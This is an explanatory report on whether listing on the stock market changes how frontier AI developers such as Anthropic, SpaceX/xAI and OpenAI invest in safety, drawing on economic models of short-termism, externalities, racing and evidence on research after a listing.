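# How a stock market listing changes safety investment at frontier AI developers

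## What changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public?

A public listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Afterwards the shares trade on an exchange such as Nasdaq, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. Before the listing, the company is private. Its founders, staff and a limited set of outside investors own it, and they usually need the company's help or consent to sell their shares.

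Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, some, like Google, have long belonged to publicly traded technology groups, while others were private start-ups funded by venture capital and cloud-computing companies. The start-ups began to join the stock market in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has started the process.

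All of these companies spend money to keep their models from doing harm, and much of that spending earns nothing in the same quarter. Stock market investors might press for less of it, press for more, or not care. Economists have studied for decades how listings affect long-term and protective spending in other industries. The evidence from newly listed American AI developers covers only six months at SpaceX and about two weeks at Anthropic.

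### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer uses, and the revenue it gives up, to reduce harm from its models. It has five parts. The first is research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend and on understanding what goes on inside them. The second is testing models before and after release to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon or would deceive the people running them. The third is security for the company's systems and above all for the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. The fourth is safeguards that use computing power while the product is running, such as a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Chips that do this work cannot serve customers. The fifth is the revenue that the developer gives up when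 it delays a model, offers it only to selected customers or switches off something that people would have paid for.

Forgone revenue is probably the largest of the five. No developer publishes a figure for it, so it has to be estimated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. If holding back a new model for one month cost a tenth of that month's sales, the company would lose $560 million. By comparison, a research group of 300 people who each cost $1 million a year would cost $300 million a year. Both assumptions are only illustrative, and some delayed sales come back later. But customers do move when a rival has the better product. Mowshowitz linked Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with others.

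The sales a developer gives up by delaying or restricting a model for safety are the safety cost that outsiders are least able to see. Accountants record salaries, chips and security contracts, though under broad headings that mix safety with everything else, but they don't record lost sales. If a model arrives in June instead of April, an outsider can rarely tell whether safety tests, a shortage of chips or ordinary bugs delayed it. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* still advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. After a listing, a developer could therefore maintain its safety research budget, and advertise that, while becoming less willing to give up sales for safety, even though those lost sales are its largest safety cost.

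### Who is listed

Most of the large companies that train advanced models already had listed shares by December 2026.

| Company | Models | Where its shares trade, and since when |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI | Nasdaq, 1986 |
| Amazon | Nova | Nasdaq, 1997 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Gemini | Nasdaq, 2004 |
| Meta | Llama | Nasdaq, 2012 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Hong Kong, 2004 |
| Baidu | Ernie | Nasdaq, 2005; Hong Kong, 2021 |
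| Alibaba | Qwen | New York, 2014; Hong Kong, 2019 |
| Zhipu | GLM | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok | Nasdaq, June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Nasdaq, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT | Private |

The two American listings of 2026 were the largest in history. SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*), and its shares began trading on 12 June. The comparable figure for Anthropic was $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The banks that ran Anthropic's sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). At the same price, the company privately sold another $26 billion of non-voting shares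 to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

In June, OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A confidential filing lets officials review a company's finances before investors see them. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company had set no date for the listing. By late October, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that it was expected in 2027.

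Some companies in the table are better evidence than others. Investors in Alphabet or Amazon are mostly buying a share of advertising, shopping and cloud computing businesses, so postponing a model matters little to either company as a whole. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Anthropic sells almost nothing but its models, so its share price should react more strongly to a decision to hold one back.

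### What a listing changes

The most obvious change is a share price that moves all day. A private company gets a new valuation only when it raises money, perhaps once or twice a year. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March 2026 was still current when it filed its papers in June. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and their second at $88.91, a fall of about 8%. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, pointed out that these trades were between investors and did not alter what the company had raised. A falling price therefore takes no money out of the safety budget, but it shows managers, staff and journalists within hours how investors have reacted to something like a delayed release.

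A listed American company publishes audited accounts every year and shorter reports every quarter. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace the quarterly reports with six-monthly ones containing the same kinds of disclosure (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). The proposal was still under debate in September, when Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warned that a choice of systems could leave the market less standardised. Under either schedule, American accounting rules require no separate line for safety. The reports show a developer's earnings and total research spending, but readers can see how much of that spending went on preventing harm only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

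A listing also changes who owns the developer. A private developer can have just a few main investors. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual savers. Many other people become owners through index funds, without choosing to buy the shares. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported that funds tracking MSCI's indexes had ten trading days to buy SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* expected most institutional investors to end up holding all the big AI companies. A small shareholder has little reason to read a developer's safety policy. A fund that owns every developer gains less when one overtakes another than a venture investor with a single stake does, but it may be no more inclined to read their safety policies.

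Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, and a listing makes those shares much easier to sell. Employees of a private company wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase some of their shares. Wheatley reported that OpenAI planned one alongside its June filing. Employees of a listed company can sell on most trading days once an initial waiting period ends. Engineers who follow the daily value of their shares have a personal reason to dislike a delayed launch, but those who have already sold enough to live on can afford to resign if they think a launch is reckless.

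Liability for misleading investors also grows. American law forbids fraud in private share sales too, but a company that lists must publish a prospectus (on a form called the S-1) and is liable for important errors in it, even honest ones. The SEC does not vouch for the prospectus, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states. Thousands of shareholders can also join in one lawsuit when the share price drops after bad news.

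Lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of, because such warnings help protect the company against the charge that it hid the danger. The warnings do not oblige the company to reduce the danger. Risks fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of Anthropic's filing, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that the entire insurance industry could not cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing says little about the risks to everybody else. Under securities law, harm to outsiders belongs in a prospectus to the extent that it could cost shareholders money.

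A stock market listing exposes a company to takeovers and activists because outsiders can buy its voting shares. A bidder can offer to buy shares directly from shareholders even if the board objects. An activist fund can buy a few per cent of the shares, publicly criticise the company's costs and nominate its own board candidates. It might target a safety budget with no visible return. How serious these threats are depends on how many votes the public receives. At Anthropic, an entity belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so a hostile bidder could not take control without them.

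Companies usually list to raise money. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering before fees, but private investors had already been providing similar sums. OpenAI's funding round in March raised $122 billion, and Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still held $131 billion. For these companies, the stock market added to an already enormous supply of capital, though a listed company can raise money there repeatedly. Axios noted that Google, listed since 2004, was planning to raise $80 billion for AI.

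Plentiful cash makes it easier for a developer to withstand a month's delay, but developers also put that cash into contracts that make delay expensive. According to Zinner, who drew on the final prospectus, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company owes those sums whether or not it has a new model on sale.

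### What directors owe shareholders

The legal duties of directors hardly change at a listing. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company owe two duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care obliges them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty obliges them to act in good faith and not for private gain, and it includes an honest effort to monitor the company's gravest risks. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess an informed, disinterested board that acted in good faith, even if its decision lost money. Directors may therefore delay a product, or fund research that takes ten years, as long as they can connect the decision to the company's long-run value. A court may rule against them if they openly put some other cause ahead of the shareholders. This limit applies before a listing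 too. Delaware's Court of Chancery enforced it in 2010 at Craigslist, a private classified-advertising company, in a dispute between eBay and the two controlling shareholders, Craigslist's founder and its chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen a different legal form, the public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

Directors have no legal duty to maximise the next quarter's profit, although many people believe a listing creates one. The duty they do have also binds the boards of private companies, but a listing increases the number of people who can sue.

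### The alternative to a listing

Private AI developers also have owners who want financial returns, so it would be misleading to compare a listed developer with one whose owners want only careful research. Venture funds generally have to return money to their own investors within a set number of years, which they do by selling their shares for more than they paid. Wheatley wrote that after OpenAI, a private company, reached a valuation of $852 billion, it came under pressure to show that it could earn enough to justify the figure. According to Wheatley, it responded by expanding the ways ChatGPT makes money, including a cheaper subscription and advertisements.

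Cloud and chip suppliers are a second group of owners with their own interests, since they earn more when a developer uses more computing power. By Zinner's account, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's shares and Google 13.4% after the offering, all without general voting rights. Suppliers can also have influence through contracts. For example, the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in steps, as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed milestones. In Zinner's view, the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier had used them to put pressure on the company. The suppliers bought more shares at the listing, so Anthropic now faces demands from both them and public shareholders.

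AI developers face competition whether or not they are listed. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it would not slow down alone. Anthropic had already loosened its best-known promise while private. The first version of its safety framework, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with published goals on which it grades itself, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounted. This counts against the idea that private developers are more patient, but it is not clear evidence, because Anthropic filed its draft listing papers about four months later, and a company preparing to sell shares may already be behaving as it thinks buyers would like.

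OpenAI said it was in no hurry because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". It did not name the plans, which could equally concern safety, financing or an unpopular product. The useful comparison is between a listed developer and a private one with the same rivals and similar computing bills. Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to that, for as long as OpenAI stays private.

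## Why might share prices discourage spending on safety?

A developer can spend too little on safety for two different reasons. One is short-termism, where managers reject safety spending because it hurts current results, even though it would make shareholders richer in the long run. The other is an externality, which here means harm to people outside the company that doesn't reduce its profits. In that case, shareholders are better off without the spending. Patient owners would therefore correct short-termism but not the externality, since the harm doesn't reduce their returns however long they hold their shares.

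A private company's profits also leave out the harm it does to outsiders. A listing could make that problem worse only by changing who makes the decisions or what they care about.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose a developer is considering delaying a new model by six weeks to run more safety tests. The numbers here are invented. The delay would cost the company $1.5 billion in lost profit and cut the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. Such an incident would cost the company $50 billion and outsiders $500 billion.

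Reducing the chance of a $50 billion loss by one percentage point is worth $0.5 billion to shareholders. The delay would cost them $1.5 billion, so they reject it. Outsiders would have gained $5 billion from the delay, so society as a whole would have gained $5.5 billion at a cost of $1.5 billion. The shareholders are right about their own interests. If managers went ahead anyway, the company's market value would fall by $1 billion even if investors were perfectly informed.

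Customers can partly narrow the gap by paying more for a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, which build products on it. The developer may underinvest in safety because it doesn't collect the full value that its safety work creates for those companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argued that fierce competition should lead developers to spend considerable amounts on preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes.

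### Losses larger than the company

If courts made the developer compensate outsiders in full, the delay would be worth $5.5 billion to its shareholders, and they would want it. But shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but not their houses or savings. The developer therefore disregards any losses beyond what the company is worth.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that people and companies have too little incentive to prevent harm they could not fully pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on making it safe. Insurance may not help, because a person with $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the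 premium on losses he would never have had to pay. The problem is smaller where the law excuses anyone who took proper care, since a company can then avoid all liability by meeting that standard.

The largest AI developers have much more to lose than Shavell's utility. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and a catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage (also invented figures). Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $15 billion to the shareholders and $200 billion to the world. The shareholders would accept a delay that cost $1.5 billion but refuse any precaution that cost more than $15 billion. A listing that raises a developer's value gives its owners more reason to be careful. But if the shares later collapsed while the company still had computing bills to pay, the owners would have little left to lose and might favour a reckless release that could rescue the company.

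### How a rational market can produce short-termism

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can cut useful spending to improve short-term profits even when investors understand everything about the practice except how much each company has cut. Many economists used to think that such short-termism required gullible investors, because investors who understood what a company had done would mark its shares down, and its managers would gain nothing.

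In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which changes as the business improves or declines, and a temporary part, such as luck with a big order. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so investors use this year's earnings to help predict those of all later years. Managers can raise this year's earnings at next year's expense by skipping projects that would have been profitable, and investors cannot observe these cuts. Managers drop the least valuable projects first, so each further cut does more damage. They care about today's share price as well as the company's future, perhaps because they will soon sell some of their own shares, a bidder might buy the company, or the company will need to issue new stock.

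A manager can raise reported earnings by cutting spending that investors can't see. Investors expect this, so before they value the shares, they subtract the amount by which they assume managers inflate earnings. Their assumption is correct, but they would subtract the same amount if a manager stopped inflating, and her company would look worse than it is. So she keeps inflating, and the company loses the value of the projects she cut. Stein compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

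The size of the distortion depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the fraction of her shares that the manager will sell at today's price, *r* the yearly return that investors require, and *k* the weight they give this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. An extra dollar of earnings raises the forecast for every later year by *k* dollars, which adds *k/r* dollars to the share price. The manager keeps cutting until the last dollar she gains this year costs the company this much next year:

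(1 + *r*) × (1 + *ak/r*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

If *a* is zero, the result is 1 + *r*, and she cuts nothing worth keeping. With invented values of 0.1 for *a*, 10% for *r* and 0.5 for *k*, the result is about $1.83, so she would reject a hidden project that returned 80% in a year, although her shareholders would accept 10%.

The model concerns spending that investors cannot identify. They can see a new factory, so managers have little reason to cut it. But extra staff to look after clients just look like high costs, and low prices meant to win customers for later look like weak sales. Much of what safety costs a developer is also hard to see from outside, especially the sales it gives up by waiting.

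Now suppose the six-week delay costs only $0.3 billion. It still saves the company an expected $0.5 billion, so shareholders gain $0.2 billion and patient owners would approve. But investors see quarterly profit fall short by $0.3 billion, and they can't tell whether safety tests or a weakening business caused it. If they take the shortfall as partly lasting, with the same *k* and *r* as before, each dollar of it lowers the company's market value by $5, for a total loss of $1.5 billion. A manager who puts weight *a* on today's price and the rest on long-run value will delay only if 0.2 × (1 − *a*) is more than 1.5 × *a*, so *a* must be below about 0.12.

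| | Delay costs $1.5 billion | Delay costs $0.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss the company avoids | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Net result for shareholders | −$1.0 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| Expected loss outsiders avoid | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Net result for everyone | +$4.0 billion | +$5.2 billion |
| Reason for refusing | Externality | Short-termism |

A manager might avoid the pressure to cut safety spending by explaining why a delay is needed, if investors believe her. Anthropic tried something like this eleven days after it listed. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). The shares closed 15.86% higher that day, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45% (EconoTimes,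 *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the delay. The shares had gained 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Even if investors clearly welcomed the delay, that would not show that the company makes every delay worth making. Stein raised the same problem about studies in which share prices rose when companies announced new investments. If managers approve only exceptionally good projects, the price rises with each announcement even though they are rejecting many others worth funding.

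### Why a listing might loosen the budget

According to the standard theory of financial markets, managers who care about the share price should also care about the distant future, because the price reflects expected profits. Suppose a company modernises its plant and the work will pay off in ten years. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even a shareholder who plans to sell next week should welcome this, because the buyer will pay for the expected profits. The paper then considers how the theory could fail. One way is excess volatility, when trades unrelated to the company's prospects move the share price, which could make capital more expensive.

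Investors do pay high prices for some companies that lose money, and in the 1980s the usual example was the biotechnology company Genentech. Stein argued that a young company's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so *k* is small and managers gain little by inflating them. A money manager told him analysts of high-tech start-ups joked that they didn't worry about current earnings until those turned positive. A bad year does more damage to an established company's share price.

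Anthropic may be close to that point. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Its investors probably still look more at sales growth than at profits, but this can also discourage spending on safety, since delaying a model slows sales growth.

Cheap capital is a better reason for optimism. In Stein's model, a company with plenty of cash faces less pressure to inflate its earnings because it doesn't have to impress buyers of new shares. Anthropic had ample cash even before its listing. However, managers who expect to sell more shares later already have a reason to inflate earnings now. Anthropic's managers may be in this position, since Mowshowitz expected the company to need more computing power than the vast amount it had already contracted for.

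A rich parent company can also protect a research unit, as Alphabet's advertising business can protect Google DeepMind. But Stein argued that investors in a mature business watch its current earnings closely, so managers may cut the research unit's funding to raise them. He described the chipmaker Analog Devices, which invested in more than a dozen young technology companies through a subsidiary. Analog's income statement did not include those companies' losses until the accounting rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984 but only $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research kept growing. Stein called this single example no more than suggestive.

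The economist Michael Jensen, whose views Stein was disputing, thought that pressure from shareholders stopped managers from wasting money on projects they liked. Some safety budgets could deserve to be cut for this reason, if they pay for research that makes the company look good without making its models safer. But investors would need to tell the useless work from the useful, and they usually know much less about it than the managers do.

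### Shareholders who care about the harm, or suffer it

The argument so far assumes that shareholders care only about money. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) argues that companies should also serve shareholders' ethical concerns, since shareholders are ordinary people who have them. The usual reply, which goes back to Milton Friedman, is that a company should make as much money as it can and let its owners give to good causes. That works for charity but fails when damage is expensive or impossible to undo, and shareholders could not use their dividends to reverse an AI catastrophe.

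In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder who votes on company policy gives some weight, between zero and one, to harm done to others. She votes for the cleaner policy if her weight is greater than the lost profit divided by the harm avoided. The $1.5 billion delay costs shareholders a net $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm to outsiders, so any shareholder with a weight above 0.2 would vote for it.

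Shareholders who favor a safety delay might still sell the company to someone who would cancel the delay. Suppose a company is worth $100 if it behaves well and $150 if it pollutes, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it and takes the money. Nobody buys a polluting company to clean it up, because that would mean paying $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales called this result "amoral drift" and predicted that listed companies would give less weight to social harm than private ones.

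Hart and Zingales conceded that American law has weakened the mechanism, since companies can now usually force a bidder to win a vote first. At Anthropic, the founders' majority of the votes blocks it. Hart and Zingales thought some drift would remain wherever boards and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, noted that shareholders were increasingly pressing companies on social and environmental issues, sometimes at the expense of market value.

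In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders care about the harm but do not suffer it. Hart and Zingales set aside a version in which shareholders are harmed too, because they thought it a strong assumption that one person is affected by every externality in the economy. The assumption is natural for a global AI catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion accepts the $1.5 billion delay, and the harm to outsiders would be spread evenly over eight billion people. Someone with $1,000 of shares loses $1 from the delay and avoids about 63 cents of expected harm. Anybody with less than about $625 of shares comes out ahead. But votes normally go with shares, so the larger holders, who lose from the delay, would outvote them. The calculation changes for a large fund that also owns much of the rest of the economy, if it chooses to count the damage to those holdings.

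### Racing without a stock market

Two months before Anthropic listed, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) made a similar argument before any of the leading start-ups had listed, and noted that OpenAI had expressed concern in its charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

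Economic models can produce a race between AI developers without including share prices. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three developers that compete for commercial leadership, where a catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all three. Each developer considers only its own share of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a published scenario rather than estimating them. Under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. On an averaged measure, the contest for leadership accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. A developer that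 slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

People behave similarly in the laboratory, at least in a simple game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe steps and risky ones that sped up their progress, and those who fell behind took more risks.

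Developers in a race can still accept some delays. While still private, Anthropic put off a training run by more than a month to protect its models from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But a race weakens the case for blaming the stock market, because a private developer with the same rivals would lose the same customers and so would also refuse the $1.5 billion delay. Only the decision about the $0.3 billion delay depends on the share price.

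A listing could still affect the race by changing how patient the developers are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If they get too far ahead of the safety research, they risk a disaster that ends both their profits. They race when the danger is low, each holds back out of self-interest when it is high enough, and either outcome is possible in between. Companies that discount future profits less hold back under a wider range of conditions. Stock market pressure for quick results would therefore make racing more likely, while a listing that freed a developer from venture investors in a hurry to cash out would make it less likely.

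## Do companies do less long-term research once they are listed?

Economists have tested for short-termism mostly by studying research and other investment, which cost money now and pay off years later, if at all. Their findings conflict. In the study with the strongest design, companies that listed kept patenting as much as before, but their inventions became less original. Some economists have found that listed companies invest less than similar private ones, while others have found that listed companies spend more on research. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things and because some of the companies needed outside money much more than others.

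None of these economists studied AI safety. Like other long-term research, a developer's safety research is slow to produce benefits and hard for investors to judge. But companies expect to profit from most of their research, so these studies are evidence about short-termism, not about the externality.

### Patents before and after a listing

A simple comparison of companies' inventions before and after they list would be misleading. Companies may choose to list soon after a breakthrough, when investors will pay most for the shares, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they stayed private.

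Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by comparing American companies that had all filed to list, some of which then withdrew and stayed private. But a company might withdraw because its technology has disappointed, so Bernstein used chance movements in the stock market. Companies often withdraw if share prices fall in the weeks after filing, while banks are finding out how much investors will pay. Bernstein compared companies that filed in the same year but faced different movements in the Nasdaq index over the next two months. A fall in those two months shouldn't affect how good a company's inventions are over the next five years, except by stopping it from listing. As a check, he looked at two-month movements in the index at other times, when they could not affect the decision to list, and found no effect on later inventions.

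In *Innovator's Dilemma*, a paper for the American think tank Third Way, Bernstein described his study of almost 2,000 technology companies and about 45,000 patents. He judged each patent by how often later patents cited it, since inventors cite the earlier work they build on. Listing reduced the novelty of a company's inventions by about 40% on this measure but did not change the number of patents. The new patents also drew on fewer kinds of technology.

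Part of the explanation is that inventors at the newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave than those at companies that stayed private. Those who left often started their own companies, and those who stayed produced patents of 48% lower quality. The companies hired new inventors, whose work was about as good as that of the inventors who stayed, and bought other companies for their technology. Purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after listing and were better than the patents the companies produced themselves.

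Bernstein found evidence against one harmless explanation for the decline in quality, which is that companies use the money they raise to move from inventing products to selling them, something they could not afford while private. Quality also fell among the largest companies, which already had the most money, and among software companies, which can bring a product to market fairly cheaply. It even fell among companies that had told investors they were listing mainly to pay for innovation.

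Quality fell much further, and more inventors left, at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board. A chief executive who holds both jobs is harder to dismiss, so Bernstein took this as evidence that managers avoid risky projects when they fear for their jobs. However, companies choose how to organise their boards, and those that give both jobs to one person may differ in other ways, for instance because a founder is still in charge.

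The study has two main limits as a guide to AI developers. First, market conditions determine only whether borderline companies list, so the 40% figure describes companies that would have withdrawn their offerings if share prices had fallen. Companies with as much demand for their shares as SpaceX and Anthropic may not have been borderline. Second, patent citations measure influence on later technology, and AI safety research rarely leads to patents.

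Bernstein did not conclude in *IPOs and Innovation* that listings harm innovation overall, noting that the prospect of a listing may encourage people to start companies and that society may gain when inventors leave to found new ones. Such departures are less reassuring for safety. If a developer's best safety researchers leave to start a company, their research may continue, but they no longer have a say in whether their old employer releases a model. The developer could buy testing tools from a start-up, much as the companies Bernstein studied bought patents, but the developer itself must still be willing to delay a release.

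Marketing researchers have found a similar pattern in the innovations that companies introduce. According to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), companies introduce more innovations after they list, but more conservative ones. This shift may be avoidable. In the American Marketing Association's *Innovation Imprinting* (2022), companies that had established routines for breakthrough innovation before they listed kept up their innovation better than others did, and attracted investors who tolerated short-term swings in results. Those companies may simply have had better ideas to begin with, but a developer known for delaying models before its listing might similarly attract shareholders who accept delays.

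### Comparing listed companies with private ones

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) uses private companies to estimate how listed companies would invest without pressure from the stock market. About 94% of the larger private companies in the United States have fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder usually runs the business. These owners know what their managers are doing and have no daily share price to worry about.

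Asker and colleagues obtained anonymous accounts of private companies from the firms that prepared them, covering 2001 to 2011. They paired each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry, giving 11,372 yearly observations for each group. On average, the private companies increased their land, buildings and equipment by 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies.

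This gap probably doesn't come from private owners wasting money, because private companies also respond more strongly to better opportunities, which merely wasteful owners would have no reason to do. Asker and colleagues measured this response using sales growth as the sign of an opportunity. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, private companies raised their yearly investment by about 1.2% of assets, and listed companies by about 0.3%.

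The difference in responsiveness was greatest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, and disappeared where they don't react at all. This fits Stein's model, in which managers gain nothing by inflating earnings that investors ignore.

Asker and colleagues also studied companies that listed without raising new money, which helps separate the effect of having public shareholders from the effect of having more capital. These companies invested more, and responded more to investment opportunities, in the five years before listing than afterwards.

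However, the comparison is a poor guide to AI developers because the data did not include research spending and most of the companies were small. The average private company in the database had assets of $13.5 million, and 71% of the listed companies in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth of all listed companies. Asker and colleagues found that companies in the largest tenth, where SpaceX and Anthropic would belong, responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private companies did.

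*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns from a representative sample of American corporations to compare investment, including research and development (R&D). Listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent about 50% more on R&D, relative to their assets, than private companies with similar observable characteristics. R&D's share of their investment was also 7.4 percentage points larger. Their lead in R&D shrank when shareholders put more pressure on earnings, but it did not disappear.

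Three of the economists described an earlier draft in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018). They followed the same companies over time and found that the R&D share of investment rose by 17 percentage points after a listing and fell sharply when a company left the stock market. The 17-point figure may be too high, because the draft also put the gap between listed and private companies at 11 points, well above the published 7.4. The economists warned that the listing might not be the cause of the rise. A company about to expand its research may list to pay for it.

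Feldman and colleagues could be right that listed companies spend more on research even if Bernstein is right that their research becomes less original. Tax returns show how much a company spent on research but not how ambitious the research was, so a company could raise its research budget while moving the money into less risky projects. Similarly, a developer could expand its "safety" budget while shifting the work from open questions about how models might deceive people to filters that customers want anyway.

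The results on physical investment are harder to reconcile. Asker and colleagues found that private companies invested much more than listed ones, while Feldman and colleagues found little difference. The studies drew on different groups of companies, and the tax returns that Feldman and colleagues used are more representative of the whole economy.

### Companies that need outside money

The effect of a listing may depend on whether the company can pay for its own projects. Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, divided industries by whether companies usually invest more or less than the cash their business brings in. They compared 2,214 pairs of similarly sized companies, one listed and one private, using financial data from 1994 to 2004.

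In industries that needed outside money, listed companies spent more on research than private ones and had better patents. In industries that could fund themselves, listed companies were no more innovative than private ones. Acharya and Xu concluded that access to capital matters more in the first case and short-termism matters more in the second.

Acharya and Xu tested whether the listing itself made the difference by studying companies close to the minimum standards for staying on Nasdaq. A company just below the line is much more likely to lose its listing than one just above it, although the two may otherwise be nearly identical. In industries that needed outside money, companies that lost their listing then invested less in innovation and produced less of it. Losing the listing had no such effect in other industries. The design is strong, but a company at risk of losing its listing has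 little in common with one whose shares are in high demand.

*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) found the same advantage for listed companies in the American natural gas industry. The industry suits this comparison because listed and private companies drill similar wells at similar cost and sell the gas at similar prices. Across 74,670 drilling projects, private companies responded 60% less than listed ones to changes in the gas price.

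The difference was greatest for expensive projects. Wells in shale rock need much more capital than ordinary wells. After shale discoveries in 102 counties, listed companies increased their drilling there by 80.5%, while private companies on average did not increase theirs. When private companies sold their shale land, they sold it to listed companies 63% of the time and to other private companies 5% of the time. Of the twelve private companies in the sample that listed after the discoveries, eleven said they needed the capital for shale.

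Investors can judge a gas well much more easily than a research project, since they know the price of gas and can soon see how much the well produces. The gas study therefore shows that stock market investors will fund expensive projects they understand, but it is weaker evidence about research whose results are hard to see.

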